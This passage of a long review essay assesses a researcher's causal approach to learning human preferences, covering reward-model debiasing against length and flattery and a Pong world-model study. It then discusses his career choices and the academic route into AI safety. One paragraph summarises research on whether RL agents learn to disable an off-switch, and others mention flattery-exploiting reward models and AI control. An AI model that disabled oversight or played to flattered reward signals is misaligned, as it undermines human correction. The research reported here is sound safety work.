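| Pull | 91% | 86% | 59% | 98% |

The stated reasons helped a lot with images but only a little with numerical data, where performance on one task got worse. Varied training data also helped, even without a causal method. Ordinary image models trained on a single task had seen only one colour on the larger cube as a result. They scored 17% on picking and 5% on pulling, far below chance.

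The paper reports up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy under distribution shift and twice the policy performance (how well robots do after training on the learned rewards) on new tasks. For instance, with numerical data and only two training tasks, accuracy on picking rose from 54% for a single-task model to 82%. On a new task, moving an object without a wall in the way, accuracy rose from 55% to 66%.

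These results are encouraging for Moreno's idea of combining behaviour with language. But a program that knew the true reward supplied the reasons, and people may give bad reasons or none. Missing reasons seem to be the smaller problem, since ReCouPLe still reached 78% on picking when three quarters of the pairs had no reason. ReCouPLe also doesn't learn a causal graph, because the user names the cause and the method makes the model rely on it.

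*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies a similar idea to chatbot answers, with a language model in place of the user. The language model lists the qualities that make an answer good and writes pairs of answers that differ in one of those qualities. Other pairs differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, and the reward model learns to treat those as ties. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, by up to 5.4%. Its success depends on how well the language model identifies the qualities people care about.

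### Can a model find the causes by itself?

Moreno hoped that a system could learn the causal variables with less help. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that this is sometimes possible. They assume that hidden variables generate each text and that only some of them depend on an irrelevant feature, such as length. If researchers can measure that feature and its influence is strong enough, a model can in principle recover all the information in the other variables.

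That independence is a strong assumption. It fails in the answer-length example, where writers who know the subject give longer and better answers. Quality then depends statistically on length, so the guarantee does not cover this case.

Ng and colleagues also prove a result for cases where nobody knows which feature is irrelevant. It relies on differences between the people who judge the answers. Each judge must care about everything that matters, and no irrelevant feature may sway all of them. If everyone likes flattery, the method will count flattery as a real preference.

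This seems to me a problem for Moreno's whole approach, because flattery does cause people to approve of an answer. An accurate causal model of their choices would include flattery, even if they would rather not be flattered. He said that the models might have to allow for psychological biases, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a bias, and causal inference cannot settle that.

In tests on small language models, the method was clearly better than an ordinary reward model, though not very accurate. For one test, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred answers in training and then weakened that correlation. Across the test conditions, the method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for the ordinary model. In a similar test with shoe reviews, where praise was correlated with mentions of colour in training, the figures were 60% and 31%. Random guessing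 scored 49% in both tests.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use larger models, with seven billion parameters, and do not require anyone to name the irrelevant features. Their system divides a model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which alone determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training removes the information that makes those estimates accurate. They report that their reward models and chatbots perform better on mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and flattery.

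Shpitser's warning about problems that only look causal applies here. If length predicts people's choices in the training data, this procedure would tend to remove length from the non-causal part, just as it would remove quality. The reported gains may be real, but it isn't clear that they come from finding causes. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also reports less sensitivity to flattery, using a method based on information theory instead of a causal model.

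There is less support for Moreno's hope that people could inspect a causal model of preferences and correct it. Ng and colleagues guarantee only that the learned variables contain the right information, possibly mixed together, so a developer might not be able to identify one variable as accuracy. This also makes the variables harder to use as nodes in an incentive diagram.

### The Atari comparison

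Nobody seems to have published the Atari experiment that Moreno proposed. He wrote in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had accepted his proposal but he had postponed the postdoc.

The closest study is probably *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025). In the game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so agents learn to watch the paddle rather than the ball. If researchers hide the opponent, an agent that had reached the maximum score starts to miss. Dillies and colleagues built a tool, COMET, that infers a game's rules by matching what appears on the screen to values in the game's memory. It correctly found the variables for the ball's speed.

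But COMET also concluded that the opponent moves at the ball's speed, since this is nearly always true and makes a simpler equation than the real rule. The researchers suggest fixing this with an intervention, by changing the ball's speed and seeing what the opponent does. COMET made the mistake in one of the simplest video games, with full access to the game's memory. Human preferences are much more complicated, and there is no memory to read them from, so Moreno was right to worry that causal models are hard to learn.

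### Are non-causal representations doomed?

Moreno's claim that non-causal representations are "almost certainly doomed to fail" outside their training conditions has not held up as he stated it. After the colour swap, Hwang et al.'s ordinary models scored from 5% to 100%, depending on the task, the type of input and how varied the training data was. The ordinary models in the truthfulness experiment got worse but stayed above chance. The causally inspired models also failed when the training data never separated the judges' aims from the prompts they saw. Non-causal models can fail outside their training conditions, as he warned, but the training data seems to matter at least as much as whether the method is causal.

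The best theoretical support for his approach is a 2024 result by Jon Richens and Tom Everitt, which the Causal Incentives group summarises as showing that a causal model is necessary for robust generalisation under distribution shift. However, the result doesn't establish how an agent must acquire that model. It might do so through ordinary training on varied data, in which case its designers would not need special causal methods. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that recent work with benchmarks has challenged the promise that causal modelling makes AI generalise robustly, and calls for a more nuanced theory.

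Alexis Bellot still thinks that the AI safety community underrates causality, and gives twelve arguments for it in *Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety* (2025). One, which is close to Moreno's, is that developers will end up training AI systems on proxies for what people value, and a proxy may stop tracking those values in new situations. If developers know which relations stay the same, they might be able to predict how the proxy will change. Bellot says only that it is "conceivable" that causal tools can formalise some versions of this problem. Most of the other arguments concern understanding AI systems, for example by inferring their beliefs, checking their plans or designing better evaluations. The case for causality in AI safety has therefore become broader than Moreno's and depends less on learning human preferences.

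He gave a 25% chance that general-purpose agents would use causal representation learning to understand the world, but he gave no date, so it is too early to say whether he was right. So far, researchers have mostly used causal ideas for a less ambitious purpose, to improve reward models and the data they train on.

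## What does he argue about careers, academia and funding in AI safety?

In March 2022, Moreno was a few months from finishing his doctorate and had to choose between AI safety and quantum computing. The AI safety option was the postdoc with Victor Veitch in Chicago. He had found Veitch through the Future of Life Institute's community of academics and emailed him without an introduction. Veitch was happy to have him as long as Moreno could work more or less independently.

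Moreno applied to three funders. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an EA fund that supports career changes into AI safety and other work, agreed to fund him. The Future of Life Institute turned him down after an interview in which he felt he hadn't explained well why the causal approach could be useful. Open Philanthropy was behind schedule and had not answered. Meanwhile, three quantum computing start-ups, Zapata, PsiQuantum and Xanadu, had made him offers, while IBM, Google and Amazon never replied.

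On 9 April he said he had "reluctantly" more or less decided on Xanadu. The job paid more than anyone in his family had ever earned, and it would let him work from Spain, keep publishing, and pick up some machine learning and software engineering. The postdoc would have meant starting again in a new research area, and he considered academic life stressful and badly paid. He still hoped to try AI safety again later, perhaps in Valencia with Hernández-Orallo. One reader replied that he could probably do so without losing much, unless the next few years were decisive.

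*Causal representation learning as a technique to prevent goal misgeneralization* includes his account that Open Philanthropy later said yes too. That means two of the three funders were willing to pay, so a lack of grant money did not keep him out of the field.

He planned to spend one day a week explaining causality papers on LessWrong instead. In *How to write a LW sequence to learn a topic*, he called this "a lesser alternative" to the postdoc, with the same aim of learning enough to do original research later. Only one instalment seems to have appeared, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, which summarises a 2021 paper by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt about agents whose actions a human can override. Agents trained with some standard algorithms, such as Q-learning, ignore this possibility, so they do not learn to disable an off-switch. They also ignore the fact that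 drinking whisky makes their later actions much more random, so they will drink it for a small reward.

Moreno had made causal representation learning central to his agenda because he thought it would be very hard to analyse an agent's incentives unless the agent contained a causal model. He learned from Langlois and Everitt's paper that the training algorithm alone is sometimes enough to predict what the agent will do, which counts against his agenda.

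### Why not hire the experts?

When Moreno explained AI safety to his family, they asked why a community with so much money didn't just hire the world's best machine learning researchers. He wasn't sure they were wrong, and in *Meditations on careers in AI Safety* he listed the answers he had heard and what he thought of them.

Some people had told him that most experts do not understand the problem well enough. He replied that this was hard to reconcile with the experts' own view that the problem is important. But people can recognize that a problem is important without knowing how to solve it. Others wanted the field to grow slowly to protect the quality of its research, and he thought this was a reason to fund experts ahead of students. He had also heard that AI safety is preparadigmatic, meaning it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success, so a newcomer can do almost as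 well as a professor. He thought people who knew AI would still be more likely to create the missing tools. Ryan Carey replied that senior researchers are less inclined to change fields.

Moreno's favourite answer was that most experts like problems concrete enough to try out on toy examples. His evidence was a comment on Scott Aaronson's blog and a tweet by Craig Gidney, another quantum computing researcher, and he admitted it was unclear. He concluded that the first priority was to make AI safety concrete enough for researchers to get absorbed in small subproblems.

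In September 2021, he had asked on the EA Forum how to make academics more enthusiastic about AI safety. One commenter replied that importance and interest were the smallest obstacles, because academics also need work that they can do, publish and get funded. The commenter added that there was no benchmark people believed in, so a few trusted experts had to think hard to judge each paper. PabloAMC answered that academics could already publish safety papers at the main conferences, and that their lack of interest seemed more of a bottleneck. Six months later, he had moved much closer to the commenter's view.

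The replies to his 2022 post gave two further reasons why money might not be enough. One commenter pointed out that experts in machine learning are not experts in AI safety, and that even Moreno knew more about it than most of them. It is hard to delegate a vague problem to people who have no model of it, and they might need a year or two to develop one. The same commenter thought that prestige and personal beliefs might matter more to top researchers than pay. Another noted that two pioneers of deep learning, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, had kept academic posts alongside their jobs at Meta and Google, and that a third, Yoshua Bengio, had stayed in academia entirely, although technology companies had surely tried to hire all three full-time. These are extreme cases, and a less famous professor might well accept money to spend a year on a new subject.

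Concrete, well-defined problems would help researchers who lack a model of the whole field, because they could start work without forming one first. Such problems would help less with someone who doesn't believe the danger is real. It is also unclear who would define them. When a commenter suggested that Moreno spend a couple of months trying to do so himself, he said he would need a couple of years in a field before he could pose good questions.

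The family's question is also a weaker argument against funding people like Moreno than it seems. As the commenter who raised prestige argued, recruiting senior people was not limited by money, so giving a grant to a junior researcher did not make it harder.

Moreno also considered earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. Jaime Sevilla thought the community should leave this to people who could earn more than a million dollars. Another commenter suggested asking the prospective employer whether it would rather have Moreno or his donations, and predicted that it would choose him even if the donations were ten times larger. A third was less encouraging, arguing that a few exceptional people probably have most of the impact in any field, and that one of the best quantum start-ups wanted Moreno while no leading AI safety organisation had sought him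 out. Moreno accepted that none had.

### The case for academia

Five days after the *Meditations* post, Moreno published *The role of academia in AI Safety*. He granted that academia is slow, bureaucratic and obsessed with credentials, and that its peer review is often poor, but argued that it is also how the world tells "knowledge from quackery". He thought that having to publish papers would force researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems, and that universities could supply the mentors newcomers need. He feared that the field could face a reputation crisis if it relied on blog posts and high-level ideas.

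He therefore wanted independent research to be the exception. He argued that science had become too difficult for volunteers and that the field needed experts in the tools of machine learning, even if that meant he and many of his readers were not the right people to solve the problem. In a LessWrong comment, he added that independent researchers have less financial stability and take longer to develop good intuitions without supervision. He suggested finding a supervisor who works outside safety but uses methods that would be useful for it.

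He also wanted to talk less about existential risk. When he first heard the argument, he felt "Pascal mugged", as if someone were using a tiny chance of an enormous loss to pressure him into acting. One commenter worried that academics who never heard about the risk might work on the wrong problem. Moreno replied that people become defensive when told that everyone could die.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed that more good safety research in universities would be welcome, but saw no reason to prefer universities in general. Someone who is already a professor may be in a great position to work there, while someone without the right credentials may be in a terrible one, and some projects do not suit academia at all. He also suspected that a university given money for a professorship in AI safety would spend it on its professors' existing work and add "AGI safety" to the press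 release. On making the field less preparadigmatic, he said that nobody had chosen this state and that researchers were still searching for the right paradigms.

Moreno answered that he had only meant to promote academic careers more than independent research, not to stop funding independent research. Byrnes then asked whether he agreed that people should decide case by case, and that the best place for a project might be a university, a company, a nonprofit or independent research. "Yes, I do indeed", Moreno replied. By agreeing, he gave up most of his claim that independent research should be the exception. He was left with the more modest recommendation to create more academic opportunities and engage more with academics, which Byrnes had never disputed.

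Another commenter read the post as proposing that the EA community state the problems and academics solve them. Byrnes doubted that academics were better even at well-defined problems. His example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs internally. He thought it had been well defined for at least two years, yet Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. Someone else objected that SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's prediction, came from universities. That is a fair point about interpretability in general, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's point about mechanistic interpretability.

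A commenter whom Moreno addressed as Simon was more hostile to academia. He thought it might solve alignment in a hundred years, when the world needed a solution in ten. He argued that because academics have to publish, they study current systems and pick quick subproblems instead of trying to understand the core difficulties. Moreno called this "a bit exaggerated". He agreed that some researchers would chase publications at the expense of the real goal, but thought even that would be an improvement on a field that could hardly measure its progress.

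Simon had also said that work on aligning current systems would not be very useful, because advanced AI would probably be quite different. Moreno pointed out that this would make Olah's research useless too. Simon then conceded that some principles would probably carry over, but he was still sure that advanced AI would not run on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Later events favour Moreno on this point. In 2025, Open Philanthropy issued a call for safety research, and its first stated motivation was to find safety techniques for language-model agents of near-human ability.

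Moreno had a harder time answering a commenter called Lukas, who suspected that anyone able to divide alignment into useful subproblems might already have solved the hardest part. Lukas thought that progress in a preparadigmatic field usually comes from one person or a small, close group, rather than from many people working through a list. Moreno replied that people always solve complicated problems by breaking them up, and that the challenge is to know where to stop simplifying, which is true but restates the difficulty. Dan Hendrycks had already given a better answer in the thread by linking to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a paper he co-wrote that contains several dozen project ideas, so at least some subproblems were ready for academics to start on. Hendrycks added that some topics, such as making AI systems honest, were easier to work on than others, such as clarifying what people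 value.

### Career risk, fellowships and the value of a postdoc

Before he had to make his own decision, Moreno asked how the community could make career changes less risky. A grant-maker had listed common reasons for rejecting applications, including the lack of a track record in the area, and Moreno asked in a comment how one would judge the record of somebody with a physics doctorate. He also found it hard to judge the quality of his own research.

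*An Emergency Fund for Effective Altruists* proposed a charity that would return part of people's donations if they fell on hard times. It would pay at most half of their lifetime donations, up to $75,000. Moreno liked the idea but wanted something closer to an unemployment fund. He argued that people should be cautious in their own lives, because 50 million does not make anyone 50 times happier than one million, but should take risks for a large upside when they try to do good. Since the same career decision often involves both, he wanted a fund to cover some of the personal risk.

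The reasoning is good, but the fund did not fit it very well. Its payouts depended on past donations, so a new graduate who had given little would get little back. *The case for EA Endeavour Career Insurance* is closer to what he wanted. It proposes insuring people directly against the failure of an ambitious career change and predicts that more people would then attempt one. Insurance would have solved only part of Moreno's own problem, because he also wanted to work from Spain. The emergency fund later received a grant from EA Funds.

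In December 2022, Moreno publicly thanked the Future of Life Institute for its community of academics and its Vitalik Buterin fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs, although it had rejected him earlier that year. He thought the community and fellowships showed newcomers an academic route into AI safety, made the field more reputable and helped people who lived far from its main centres. He was helping to review that year's doctoral applications. Most of the ones he saw were outstanding, and most came from a handful of universities. He inferred that the institute could expand the programme without lowering its standards, and that it might be a good place to donate. This seems plausible, although strong applications from a few universities don't guarantee equally strong candidates elsewhere.

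In July 2024, he asked on the EA Forum how much good different AI safety professionals do compared with whoever would otherwise have the job. He was most interested in a postdoc who evaluates AI systems for safety and can supervise doctoral students, and he suggested expressing the value in donations. The only other commenter asked what he was comparing the postdoc with and gave no estimate.

PabloAMC has said less about how funders should divide their money. In a recent comment, he wrote that the EA community has spent too little on the danger of AI concentrating power and too much on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they want to, though he may have been suggesting a topic for debate. He thinks that most small donors, himself included, are bad at judging evidence outside their own field.

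### Entering the field in 2025 and 2026

The field that Moreno wanted academics to join has become much more popular and much harder to enter. The late 2025 article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, in Transformer, reports that applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years. The programme was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities too, and said they had no shortage of students. Moreno had feared that talk of existential risk would put academics off. It probably did for years, because most of them saw the people worried about it as a fringe group. The subject has since spread through computer science departments as the idea of transformative AI has become more mainstream.

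Funding is also available for people with experience in another field. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving, the publication's main funder, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on its programme for "navigating transformative AI", which funds nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. *AIAF Fellowship 2026* advertised eight weeks of paid alignment research and was open to people from other fields at any career stage. However, it had only six places and called for a strong background in machine learning, which Moreno did not have in 2022. Someone in his position today would probably find a suitable programme more easily, but would face far more competition for a place.

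Moreno has acted on his advice by helping set up an academic programme on AI evaluation, which ran from February to May 2026, first online and then for a week in Valencia. The organisers argued that a maturing field should have academic courses, and that credentials help convince decision-makers. They planned to turn the pilot into a full master's degree. Mason-Williams (2026), in *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, writes that more than 600 people applied for 40 places. Coefficient Giving paid for the programme, and the speakers came from companies, nonprofits and government bodies as well as universities. This fits what Moreno conceded to Byrnes better than his original post.

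His worry about the field's reputation has held up well. Transformer describes a community whose members often fund, employ, befriend and date one another, which makes groupthink more likely. Language processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. Shpitser earlier made much the same complaint about machine learning researchers who take up causality.

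The case for peer review is more mixed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in the rest of the world. Overworked reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT write their reviews. Universities also cannot afford to train the most advanced models, which took more than 100,000 specialised chips in 2025. Evaluation is probably a better subject for universities, because researchers can test a model without building it.

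Companies have become a less attractive alternative to universities since 2022, because they restrict what their researchers can publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there scrutinized papers, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. A professor can publish a result that embarrasses an AI company without the company's permission. Moreno's post did not mention this advantage, but it may now be the best argument for universities.

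Researchers can also write papers without joining a university. *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open* advertises a 13-week programme in London where teams of three or four take a project from a question to a submitted paper, supervised by an experienced researcher. Recent participants have published at workshops of the main machine learning conferences. The programme provides much of what Moreno wanted from academia, including supervision, outside review and a concrete result, in far less time than a doctorate or a postdoc.

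The field has also moved towards the concrete problems he asked for. FAR.AI, where he once worked, says in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) that the field is maturing from exploratory research towards "concrete, tractable problems", such as designing evaluations that still work when someone tries to defeat them. FAR.AI has an interest in saying so, but the programmes above also expect newcomers to finish a defined project within weeks or months, which would be difficult without concrete problems to work on.
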